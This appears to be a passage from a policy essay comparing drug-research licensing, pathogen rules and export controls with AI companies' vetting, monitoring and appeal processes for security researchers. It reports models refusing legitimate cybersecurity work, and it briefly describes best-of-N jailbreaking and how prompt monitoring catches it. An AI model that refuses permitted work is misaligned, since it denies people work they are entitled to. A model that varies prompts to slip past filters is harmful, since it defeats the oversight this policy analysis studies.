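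After reports that MDMA (ecstasy) eased the involuntary movements of people with Parkinson's disease, Nutt's group started developing legal chemical relatives of MDMA as a treatment. Shops then began selling similar compounds as recreational drugs, and Britain banned a class of compounds broad enough to include those the group was developing. Several sites were sharing the work. Not all of them could afford a Schedule 1 licence, which cost about £5,000 with the extra security, and the project ended.

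In the other case, scientists were developing relatives of ketamine to treat pain and depression. After one or two appeared on the recreational market, the government put hundreds in Schedule 1. Ketamine itself stayed in Schedule 2, although it can cause dependence and bladder damage. British scientists could therefore easily study ketamine, but not the relatives that might have been safer.

These cases are good evidence that a ban can stop research, because the work was already under way and Nutt can say what ended it. But they don't show how often this happens, since Nutt chose them to support a campaign for looser rules, and scientists whose work survived a ban have less reason to write about it.

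Some of Nutt's other evidence is weaker. He notes that only four British hospitals held a Schedule 1 licence, while every hospital could hold heroin. But hospitals keep heroin to treat pain and would stock it even if nobody did research. Nutt also points out that scientists ran six trials of LSD for alcoholism before governments banned it, and a later analysis found an effect as large as that of any current treatment. Hardly anyone followed up on the trials for 50 years. The licence requirement probably contributed to that, but LSD's reputation also worsened in the 1960s, which would have discouraged funders under any rules.

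Freeman, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Restrictions on drugs with medical value*, reported a survey of the British Association for Psychopharmacology that received 23 detailed replies. All but two suggested improvements to the rules. One psychiatry professor had a student who needed 10 milligrams of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Trouble obtaining it delayed the student's PhD, and the professor gave up that line of research: "I no longer work on controlled drugs." Another respondent routinely gave Schedule 2 drugs to animals but said that the extra licence required for Schedule 1 drugs effectively ruled out using them.

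The second reply is particularly useful because the scientist, laboratory and type of experiment were the same, and the main difference was the licence. The survey could also reach someone who had quit, because it went to members of a profession and not to licence holders. But people with a grievance are more likely to reply, and 23 replies can't show what share of the profession had similar experiences. Nutt was also one of the authors.

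Short projects seem to suffer most. Academics told Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs that a licence took around a year to get, while many grants lasted three years (*Consideration of barriers to research part 2*, 2023). The delay made it hard to run pilot studies, the small, quick experiments that scientists use to win money for larger ones. A scientist who can't run the pilot may never apply for the larger grant, so the licensing requirement can prevent a project that neither the funder nor the licensing office ever hears about.

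Research organizations told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that students and junior scientists in particular choose topics that don't need a Schedule I registration. This makes sense, because a doctoral student has only a few years to finish and no earlier publications to fall back on. Three organizations also described a stigma that worries scientists, universities, trial volunteers and funders, and a faster registration form would do little to reduce it.

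NIDA, itself a federal agency, has made the same complaint. It told Congress that the registration rules can "deter or prevent scientists from pursuing such work" (Marijuana Moment's *Top Federal Drug Agency Tells Congress About Marijuana Research Barriers*). Its director, Nora Volkow, said that even she was reluctant to study Schedule I drugs because of the "cumbersome" rules (Marijuana Moment's *Top Federal Drug Official Personally Hesitates To Study Marijuana*). Volkow presumably has access to better advice on the rules than almost any other scientist, so confusion about the forms probably does not fully explain her reluctance.

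Howard, Neill and colleagues used interviews to compare British scientists who study Schedule 1 drugs with others who study less restricted ones. Chu, Bunn and Neill, in *UK Government supports ACMD plan to enable research with schedule 1 medicines*, cite its finding that some researchers won't do Schedule 1 research because of the barriers. This is direct evidence that the barriers deter researchers, but it doesn't show how many.

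### The DEA's reply

DEA officials answered that people who want to study Schedule I drugs are doing so, citing the 819 scientists approved for such research and the agency's record of approving every fentanyl applicant. In written comments to GAO, the DEA disputed that Schedule I had stalled research and said nothing had impeded research on fentanyl-related substances.

Schedule I does not completely ban research, since it has 819 registrants. To show that it deters nobody, the DEA would also need to know how many people would have registered under lighter rules. It can't get that number by comparing schedules. Schedule I accounted for about 9% of researcher registrations in 2024, but the other schedules include anesthetics and painkillers that laboratories use on animals every day, so they would have more registrants under any rules.

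The approval record is even less informative, because it covers only people who applied. GAO didn't interview the 28 fentanyl applicants either, since the DEA's data didn't include their names. Nobody asked whether any of them had dropped part of a project to make approval easier.

The evidence that Schedule I has stalled research is less independent than it looks. GAO relied on three research organizations and two articles for its claim that research on particular treatments had stalled, and one of the articles was the review by Nutt, King and Nichols. The other was *An Ethical Exploration of Barriers to Research on Controlled Drugs*, by Andreae and colleagues, who called the literature on the subject "surprisingly sparse". Britain's advisory council, the ACMD, acknowledged in *MDR 2001 Scheduling and its impact upon research* that it had not formally examined the question until a minister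 asked it to in September 2016.

The DEA and its critics mostly don't contradict each other, because the DEA is describing people who applied for registration and the critics are describing people who didn't. The critics have shown that the rules deter some scientists, but neither side has a good estimate of how many.

Publication records could help measure the chilling effect if somebody compared papers on a drug before and after it entered Schedule I with papers on a similar drug that stayed out. A simple count isn't enough. *A bibliometric analysis of the cannabis and cannabinoid research literature* (Ng and Chang, 2022) describes a large increase in cannabis papers over two decades, although the US government kept marijuana in Schedule I throughout. Public interest was growing and much of the research took place in other countries, so the increase is compatible with a strong chilling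 effect on American scientists or with none.

Britain may soon provide a better test. In July 2025, the government decided that universities and hospitals would no longer need a Home Office licence for Schedule 1 research, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Government response to ACMD report on barriers to research*. Clinical trials with the usual health approvals would not need one either. The advisory council had also recommended that the Home Office design a way to evaluate such changes (Cannabis Industry Council's *Government announces research changes*).

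The evaluation should count new projects by people who have never held a licence, since those are the people the old rule might have deterred. Laboratory research at private companies could serve as a comparison, because the exemption for universities and hospitals doesn't cover it. If university projects increase much more than company projects, the licence was probably a serious barrier.

### What happened when the US dropped a special license

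A change in addiction treatment provides stronger evidence, although it concerns doctors rather than researchers. Buprenorphine reduces cravings and withdrawal in people addicted to opioids. Until January 12, 2023, doctors who wanted to prescribe it for addiction needed a permission called an X-waiver in addition to an ordinary DEA registration. Physicians had to complete eight hours of training and then faced periodic audits, according to *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025). Fewer than 5% of physicians had the waiver in 2020.

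Public health experts expected removing the waiver to bring treatment to many more people. The national figures come from the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*, and the Massachusetts figures from Hayes and colleagues, who compared the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prescribers, December 2022 and 2023 | About 42,100 | 53,600 | +27% |
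| US patients starting treatment, December 2022 and 2023 | 46,500 | 48,200 | +4% |
| Massachusetts prescribers in a typical month | 2,668 | 2,873 | +8% |
| Massachusetts patients in a typical month | 37,014 | 35,745 | −3% |

Nationally, between 810,000 and 830,000 people had a buprenorphine prescription in each month of 2022, and that number changed little in 2023. With 11,500 more prescribers, the average number of patients per prescriber fell from roughly 20 to 15. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) summarized a separate study that also found more prescribers and fewer patients per prescriber.

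Hayes and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the real figures with a projection of the earlier trend, and found no clear difference. Their best estimate was an immediate drop of 1,144 prescriptions a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 4,084 to a rise of 1,795. Massachusetts doctors wrote about 62,000 prescriptions a month before the change, so an immediate rise of more than about 3% is unlikely. The study can't rule out slower growth, because doctors may need more than a year to change their habits.

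An earlier reform had similarly small effects. In 2021, the government dropped the training requirement for anyone treating up to 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined communities in four states. By May 2022, the change was associated with 66 more patients in the Massachusetts communities, an increase of 1.7%, and with no increase in Kentucky, New York or Ohio.

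The timing may have hidden some of the benefit of ending the waiver. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) notes that at about the same time, states resumed checking who was eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Some patients probably lost the coverage that paid for their treatment. Between 2018 and 2024, prescribing rose by 27.3% in states that expanded Medicaid during those years and fell by 2.1% in states that never did. Some states also restricted prescribing by nurses or required an insurer's approval before treatment.

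Practical help seems to have achieved more than removing the waiver. The Michigan Opioid Collaborative offered doctors free consultations and training, expanding county by county. According to the University of Michigan, the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply in counties soon after the service arrived, but not in counties still waiting for it. The study ended in 2020, so this growth happened while the waiver was still in force. The program may have started where doctors were keenest, but the timing of the increases makes that explanation less likely.

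France's experience suggests that licenses can matter. Hayes and colleagues cite research on France's deregulation of buprenorphine in the 1990s, when the use of medication for opioid addiction rose by more than 95% in four years and overdose deaths fell by 79%. Deregulation may have a much larger effect where patients can easily see a doctor and pay for the drug.

Thousands of people began prescribing once the US waiver was gone, so it did have a chilling effect. But other obstacles, such as insurance and doctors' time, held back most of the treatment that patients lacked. The same could be true of Schedule I research. Without registration, a pharmacologist who wanted to study a fentanyl variant would still need a grant, a supplier and an ethics committee's approval. Scientists who blame registration for all the missing research therefore probably overstate its effect, even if they are right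 that it stopped them.

AI access has fewer of these other obstacles. An approved security tester can use the unlocked model the same afternoon, without finding a patient or waiting for an insurer. Removing or easing a check could therefore change the amount of security work more than ending the waiver changed the amount of treatment.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register before they could possess any pathogen on an official list, and everyone with access to pass a security check. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval.

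*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reports the results of a study by Dias and colleagues (2010) that compared research on two listed pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium. Papers on the listed pathogens increased markedly after the controls began, and new scientists and more institutions took part. However, American scientists published less on anthrax with foreign colleagues.

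That might suggest the rules had no chilling effect, but the government also spent much more on this research after the attacks. When Dias and colleagues counted papers per million dollars of funding, they found a steep decline:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
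| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unlisted bacterium, also became more expensive, so the rules did not cause all of the increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of research rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues didn't account for the kind of research or the rising price of animal studies in high-security laboratories. A sudden increase in funding may also produce fewer papers per dollar because laboratories spend it on buildings and equipment first. Morse helped design the original rules in the 1990s, so he has some interest in defending them, but these objections seem right.

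In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of surveyed scientists who worked with listed pathogens said that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up working with these pathogens. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate the pathogens, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That fear deters research separately from the paperwork, and a shorter form wouldn't remove it.

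Many of the newcomers in the study didn't stay. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A count of new entrants would have made the field look healthy while it was losing the people it had trained. The pathogen case also shows that generous funding can outweigh a chilling effect. AI companies should remember this if applications to their programs rise quickly, because demand for security work could be growing fast enough to hide a large number of people who give up.

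### Security researchers and export controls

Security researchers were in a dispute over licensing a decade before AI companies began vetting them. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools for building and operating "intrusion software". The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But the controls also covered technical knowledge for developing such software, which could include the details of an exploit that a researcher sends to a foreign software maker.

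The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received hundreds of mostly critical comments. Security companies and researchers warned that they would need export licenses to report flaws across borders, share attack samples or even talk to foreign colleagues in the same company. The department didn't adopt the proposal, and US negotiators went back to ask for changes.

In 2015, the controls led HP to withdraw from running Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, because licenses to move exploits between countries were hard to get. The American rule was still a proposal, but Japan had already adopted the controls. HP could afford export lawyers, while an independent researcher with the same problem would have had less help and would not have issued a press release.

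In 2017, the Wassenaar countries exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The Commerce Department issued a new rule in 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Its exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets people send the controlled tools to most countries without a license. The exception's limits depend on the country and on whether the recipient is a government. It doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

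The 2015 comments were forecasts by people who opposed the rule, so they are weak evidence of how much research it would have stopped. The later exemptions are better evidence that the original wording covered ordinary defensive work, because governments that wanted the controls agreed to narrow them. But the exemptions don't show how many researchers had kept a flaw to themselves before the controls were narrowed.

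Under the exception, researchers no longer have to apply for most exports, but they have to decide whether it covers each one. Because a mistake could be a crime, cautious researchers may stay well within the limits. An AI company could cause the same problem with vague rules about prohibited use, even if its application form took only five minutes to complete.

### Defenders and AI safeguards

The evidence about AI safeguards is much thinner and consists largely of individual accounts, many from people who persisted. AppSec Santa's author, for example, was blocked while studying a worm, applied to Anthropic's program and got approval the same day. The newsletter also links to a user's GitHub complaint titled "Opus 4.6/4.7 refuses to do any cybersecurity research". A complaint like this shows that the user was frustrated, but not whether they dropped the work, switched models or did it by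 hand.

Switching is probably common, because AI users have alternatives that drug researchers lack. Someone Claude refuses can try an open-weight model within minutes. The work then continues, perhaps with a weaker tool, and the company that blocked it sees only that the customer stopped asking. Researchers may also change targets, as independent researchers did when they turned from Glasswing members' software to other companies'. This shows how quickly researchers can change targets, but not that a block deterred them, since they may have expected the members to find the easy flaws first.

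Independent researchers and students have more reasons than companies to stay away. AppSec Santa found three companies that had announced approval in the program's first weeks: Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND. Its author, who was also approved, concluded that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published research or a security firm with customers. Four known approvals are too few to establish that, and companies are more likely than students to announce an approval.

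The advice could deter people even if it was wrong. A student who has published nothing may read it and decide that applying is pointless. Anthropic's Defense Access doesn't require published work, so that student might well qualify. The company could easily fix this by publishing examples of successful applications from students and hobbyists.

Researchers outside the United States may also worry that a foreign company will keep a record of their work, or that the US government will see it. The second worry is justified for Anthropic's highest tier, because the government takes part in the review. At lower tiers, a clear statement of what the company shares and with whom would help applicants judge the risk.

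Some people don't apply because they aren't allowed to, rather than because they are deterred. Freelance testers, for example, can't apply for either company's penetration-testing tier, so those who need it are missing from the count of rejected applicants. The companies could add a button for such people to register their interest, which would at least show how many there are.

### Measuring the people who never apply

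AI companies can measure deterrence better than the DEA can, because they already have a record of many of the people they deter. A pharmacologist who decides against a Schedule I project never contacts the agency, but a security tester usually learns about the licensing program when a filter blocks a request. The company therefore knows which account it blocked and whether its holder later applied.

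The company can follow these accounts through each stage. The numbers here are invented:

| Stage over three months | Accounts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked on work that approval would unlock | 10,000 | |
| Started an application | 800 | 8% |
| Submitted it | 500 | 63% |
| Received approval | 450 | 90% |
| Used the unlocked capability within 30 days | 300 | 67% |

This company could truthfully advertise a 90% approval rate, although only 3% of the blocked accounts ended up using the capability.

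The 9,200 accounts that never started an application include people who were merely curious and attackers, whom the company should want to deter. To estimate how many were legitimate users, trained reviewers could examine a random sample. Suppose they judge that 60% of the sample was probably doing legitimate work, which suggests a total of about 5,520 accounts. The company then surveys those users, and 25% of those who reply say they abandoned the task because of the application. If the others behaved the same way, the program deterred about 1,380 legitimate users, nearly three times as many as applied.

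That estimate could be far too high, because people who abandoned a task may be more willing to answer. If 20% replied and none of the others had abandoned a task, the number falls to 276. The company should publish both figures along with the response rate. It should also ask what people did instead, since much less is lost when a tester finishes the job with another model than when a hospital's network goes untested.

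Unfinished applications are easier to study because the company can record the last question each person reached. If half of these people stop at the request for a government ID, the problem is probably privacy rather than the length of the form. The company doesn't need to keep the answers people typed before leaving.

The Michigan program suggests an experiment that wouldn't weaken security, because everyone would still have to pass the same check. The company could randomly choose half of the users it blocks and offer them help with the application, such as a short call or a worked example. If more people in the helped group apply, qualify and use the capability, the difference measures how many the paperwork had deterred. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in applications from 8% to 10%, the company would need about 3,200 users in each group. A company with a popular model could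 probably find that many within weeks.

Rule changes, such as Anthropic's new sign-in requirement for Defense users on December 15, provide another test. If more Defense users than usual stop using the program in the following month, but there is no such increase among Red Team users, who already meet the requirement, then the change is the likely reason. Some of those who leave might have been careless with their accounts, so the company should ask a sample of them why they left.

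None of these methods reaches people who never sent a request because they had heard that the model would refuse. Reaching them requires a survey beyond the company's customer list, like the one the British psychopharmacologists ran with their professional association. Respondents could be found at student security competitions, at conferences in several countries, and in the public credits for people who report software flaws. The survey should ask about particular tasks in the past year, because a general question about whether safeguards get in the way mostly measures annoyance. An independent group should publish separate results for students, freelancers and researchers outside the United States.

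Finally, a company should check what approved users do with their access. The end of the waiver added many prescribers but few patients, and an AI company could likewise approve thousands of people who open the model once and never return. It should report how many still use the unlocked capability after three months and how many flaws they have helped to fix. If approvals double and those numbers do not rise, the application was not the main obstacle, and the company would do better to spend its money on training and support than on a shorter form.

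## Monitoring, refusal and removal

The DEA and the AI companies both monitor people after approving them. The DEA can check a researcher's stock of drugs, while an AI company can examine the work itself if it keeps a copy. But many security testers have promised their clients that nobody else will have a copy. Both systems also have to refuse or remove some people, who need a way to show that the decision was wrong.

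### Why companies keep requests

If a company deletes each request right after running a classifier on it, it cannot compare that request with later ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the filter. One prompt may look unremarkable, but hundreds from the same account are hard to explain innocently.

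Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers for 30 days when people use Mythos, Fable or any later model it considers similarly capable. Automated systems scan the exchanges. Staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those the systems flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

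Most CVP members have to allow retention, and Anthropic also requires human review of flags by default. Monitoring doesn't guarantee that a program enforces its own rules. Helton, an approved user, reported in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the CVP's stated limits were not firm.

### Keeping clients' flaws secret

Suppose a testing firm finds a way into a hospital's patient records and has promised to tell only the hospital. If the firm uses Claude to confirm the flaw, a description of it may be stored for 30 days. Anthropic expects to keep flagged exchanges longer only in rare cases, but these may be less rare for red teams, because their work includes writing exploits and the monitoring is designed to detect attempts to develop attacks. The exchanges describing the hospital's flaw are therefore probably among those a reviewer is most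 likely to read.

The simplest protection is zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as keeping neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. ZDR protects the hospital's secret, but the company can no longer compare requests over time.

Anthropic has gradually relaxed its rules on ZDR. In April, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations that used ZDR. By July, they could join the CVP through a separate workspace that stored data. Some organizations can now use ZDR on every model in the program, but only for internal work. This excludes a testing firm's work for clients, whose secrets it is most likely to have promised to keep.

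Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a compromise in which the customer holds the stored data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, and OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems still look for patterns across requests, but the companies' staff don't need to read the requests.

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | What the AI company's staff can see after a flag |
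|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | With Anthropic or a cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved reviewers can read the exchange |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere, once the company has processed the request | No content |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | In the customer's own cloud account | Flags go to the customer, with no need for Anthropic staff to review them |
| Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The type and severity of the alert |

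Customer-held storage works well against a stolen login or a rogue employee at a large company, because the security team that receives the alert is separate from the person who triggered it. In a two-person testing firm, the same tester might trigger the alert and receive it. OpenAI's version seems better at catching a dishonest firm, because OpenAI learns what type of activity triggered the alert and can act on it.

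Small firms may have to wait for either version. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and hasn't yet made it generally available. OpenAI already requires Private Safety Processing for any project that combines GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR, but Daybreak approval doesn't include ZDR.

### How the DEA refuses or revokes a registration

The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration only on grounds set out in law, such as a false application or the loss of a state license. It must first issue an order to show cause, a notice that lists its allegations and proposes a penalty. Under the rule quoted in the DEA's *Immacula Michel, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2025), a recipient who doesn't request a hearing within 30 days loses the right to one. The recipient must also answer the allegations within 30 days. In another case published by the DEA, a recipient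 requested a hearing in time but filed no answer, and the government moved to end the proceedings.

An administrative law judge, who works for the DEA but doesn't bring its cases, hears the evidence and recommends a result. The head of the agency or a deputy then decides and publishes the reasons. The losing side has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. Published documents also show some of the agency's reversals. In October 2026, for example, a list of new DEA documents included a correction to the agency's withdrawal of a case against a dentist.

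Even a simple case can take more than a year. DEA's *MCRGC, LLC; Decision and Order* (2025) concerns a company that applied to grow marijuana. The agency alleged that the company had no site to inspect, no state license, no Schedule I research registration and no agreement to supply a registered researcher. The company didn't ask for a hearing, yet 17 months passed between the order to show cause and the published decision.

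If the DEA sees an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend a registration before any hearing. It suspended a Colorado doctor's registration this way in October 2024 and published its final decision in February 2026, according to the DEA's *John Bender, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2026). A 16-month suspension could close a medical practice or a laboratory before anyone has decided whether the suspension was justified.

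The right to a hearing also depends on the DEA having a judge to hold it. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues reported in *Oyez, Oyez, Oyez!* (2025) that the agency had three administrative law judges in January 2025 and none after August 1, when the last one retired after postponing all hearings indefinitely. A preliminary order from DEA (2026) shows that the agency's hearing office was working on marijuana's rescheduling in June, but it doesn't show that registrants' hearings had resumed.

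### Twelve years to lose a case

Lyle Craker, a horticulturist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 for a registration to grow marijuana for medical research. His sponsor was the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit that wanted to develop marijuana into a prescription medicine. The government already supplied research marijuana through NIDA, and Craker wanted to provide an independent source.

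The DEA took three years to respond, issuing an order to show cause on December 10, 2004 (DEA's *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application*, 2009). One of the order's two grounds was that an international drug treaty required the government to limit research marijuana to NIDA's supply. Craker requested a hearing. Before it began, the judge excluded two witnesses because both sides agreed that legitimate research was under way, which made evidence of marijuana's medical benefits irrelevant (ACLU's *In the Matter of Lyle Craker, A Timeline*).

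In 2007, after two weeks of testimony, Judge Mary Ellen Bittner recommended approval. Scientific American's *No way, dude* reports that she found researchers didn't have enough marijuana and that the risk of diversion from Craker's laboratory was "minimal". Courthouse News reported that NIDA had refused to supply some researchers who already held DEA registrations and approval from health officials.

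The DEA's deputy administrator rejected the recommendation in 2009, finding NIDA's supply good enough, and declined to reconsider in 2011. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in April 2013, deferring to the agency's interpretation of the law (Justia's *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (2013)). The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine behind that deference in 2024.

Craker got written reasons, a hearing and a judge who hadn't made the original decision, but one official could still overrule that judge. The published reasons at least let outsiders compare the judge's and the official's views of NIDA's supply. An AI company would do well to be as open but to decide much faster, because Craker's case took twelve years, about 22 times as long as the lead that closed models currently have over open-weight models on cyber tasks.

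### What happens to petitions without a deadline

Some religious groups want to use a Schedule I drug as a sacrament. In 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that the government must justify banning such use for the particular believers involved, not just point to the drug's general dangers. The DEA responded by creating a petition process. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) examined that process in a review of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms.

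Between fiscal year 2016 and January 2024, the DEA received 24 petitions and granted none of them. Petitioners withdrew three of the six petitions for psilocybin, and the other three had been pending for between 8 months and more than 3 years. Two petitions for other drugs had been pending for almost 5 years and almost 8 years.

A petitioner must describe the religion, its practices, the drug and the amounts it plans to use, and sign under penalty of perjury. If the DEA asks for more information and gets no reply within 60 days, it treats the petition as withdrawn. The DEA has no deadline of its own. Petitioners may not use the drug while they wait, even in a ceremony. Successful petitioners must then apply for a registration and follow the usual rules on storage, records and inspections.

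The DEA also decides whether a belief is sincere. Its internal guidance lists relevant factors from court cases, but its public guidance doesn't give the standard it uses. This omission is particularly hard on people from traditions that have used psilocybin for generations without keeping documents, because they don't know what would count as proof.

GAO interviewed nine lawyers and advocates, five of whom called the process confusing. Several complained that petitioners could wait for years without news. DEA officials replied that petitioners could ask their local office for an update at any time. Interviews with nine people chosen for their expertise can't establish how most petitioners felt, but the DEA's own records show the long waits.

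Some of the 24 petitions without an approval may have been weak, so the number alone doesn't prove that the DEA was unfair. The agency did give one church, Soul Quest, its reasons for refusing a petition to use ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic tea. It refused partly because it thought the church was promoting the tea for self-help and therapy rather than religion. Soul Quest could challenge that refusal in court. A group that has waited years for an answer has no decision to challenge, so a delay can be worse for it than a refusal.

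GAO recommended that the DEA explain what information it wants, publish its standards, set deadlines and tell petitioners about progress. The DEA, which had started drafting a new rule in 2019, agreed to all four recommendations in 2024. It sent the draft to the Office of Legal Policy on January 12, 2026, and got it back with comments a month later. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

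### What refused AI users can do

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects for the CVP can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that some eligible applicants would be declined by mistake, and offered a form for reports and appeals. The current CVP page tells rejected applicants only to reapply. Reapplying may be quicker than appealing, and it lets them add evidence, but they have to guess what was missing.

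OpenAI's Daybreak applicants can try again only if the verification system offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or describe the checks behind it. Earlier in 2026, a staff member told a researcher on OpenAI's forum that the program allowed no retries or appeals (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). The researcher said that he had passed OpenAI's identity check, that Anthropic had already approved him for the CVP, and that a colleague on his team had got into TAC. He suspected a software bug, but nobody gave him enough information to find out.

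| | DEA registration | Religious petition | Anthropic's CVP | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Allegations first, then a published decision | Written decision | Not promised | Support can't explain the checks |
| Time to a first decision | Limits in law for research | No limit | Targets of two days or two weeks; none for the highest tier | No target |
| Next step | Hearing, if the DEA has a judge | Court review | Reapply after seven days | Retry if the system allows it |
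| Outside review in the rules | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | None | None |

Both companies can also remove approved users. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms for organizations in TAC go further and let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately and cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses the approved accounts in breach of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, which is a serious risk for a small firm.

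OpenAI also removes individuals automatically if they turn off its account protections. These users know why they lost access, but turning the protections back on doesn't restore it. They have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse them. Similarly, one user lost TAC access in July because of a change of payment plan. The user then bought an eligible plan, but the system kept prompting them to retry verification (*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*).

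### How much discretion a company should have

Companies have good reasons to suspend access immediately, but those reasons don't justify making every suspension permanent without a review. The best argument for company discretion is speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's simulated company network took just over five hours, so a company can't hold a hearing before it cuts off a stolen account. A wrongly removed tester can also apply to a competitor.

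Secrecy is another reason for discretion, because an attacker who learns which signal exposed him can avoid it next time. The company can still give a general reason, such as an expired certificate or use outside the approved work. OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to send alerts from automated monitoring to customers with their own storage. If such a customer, for example a bank, can see what set off an alert, the companies need a better reason than secrecy for telling an independent researcher nothing, though they could reasonably argue that they know the bank better.

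Mistakes are the strongest reason to limit discretion. OpenAI says a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologized and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. When the company knows it caused the problem, it should restore access without requiring a new application, unless it has a separate reason not to.

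Figures on ordinary account bans suggest how useful an appeal can be. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* covers all of its users, not just those in the CVP:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

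About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but the success rate more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so the 10.6% success rate doesn't apply to every ban. Still, Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its own decisions in six months. Its reviewers may be more careful with CVP applications, but it would be surprising if they made no mistakes.

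Favoritism is harder to detect. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak Red already seem to favor large vendors. An organization can also take problems to its OpenAI account team, while an individual has to rely on support staff who can't change the result. Large customers may get better treatment even if nobody intends it.

A company could also use a safety program to keep out competitors or critics. OpenAI already prohibits customers from using its services to develop competing AI models. That is an ordinary commercial term, but a security firm that builds its own models could reasonably worry that a refusal has more to do with competition than safety. Researchers who publish ways around a company's filters have a similar worry, because their work embarrasses the company but depends on access. Neither company publishes figures that would show whether these fears are justified.

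### A minimum process for a private program

An AI company should give every refused or removed user a reason, though it doesn't need to hold courtroom hearings. A short list of categories would cover most cases: identity, evidence of skill, security conditions, intended use, activity outside the approved work, and a confidential sign of misuse. If the evidence is confidential, the company can withhold the details but should still name the category. It should also tell the user what they could change, if anything.

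For ordinary refusals, a second reviewer should answer within the same target time as the original application. Suspensions need a faster answer because a testing firm may have work under contract. Five business days seems reasonable, with access remaining off if there is evidence of misuse. If the company misses a deadline, the case should go to a named senior manager. For tiers with no target time, the company should set a date for a decision or a progress report, so that applicants don't wait as the religious petitioners did.

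The second reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision and does not work in sales. Craker's case suggests also requiring any executive who overrules the reviewer to record why. If a company refused 1,000 applicants a year and 200 asked for a one-hour review, the reviews would take about a tenth of one employee's time.

The reviewer may need to see work that the user has promised to keep confidential. Under Private Safety Processing, the user can share relevant material with OpenAI for an appeal, but a tester may need the client's permission first. The company should accept a redacted record, or a statement from the client that it authorized the test, so that the tester can regain access without breaking that promise.

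An outside auditor should examine a random sample of refusals and removals each year, including the confidential evidence. If the auditor checked 200 cases and found 10 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The auditor should also read every case involving a competitor or critic, because a random sample might include none. The company should publish the results, along with the number of reviews requested, decisions reversed and deadlines missed. Anthropic already publishes comparable figures for account bans and could add the CVP's figures to the same page.

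## How strict the check should be: a worked calculation

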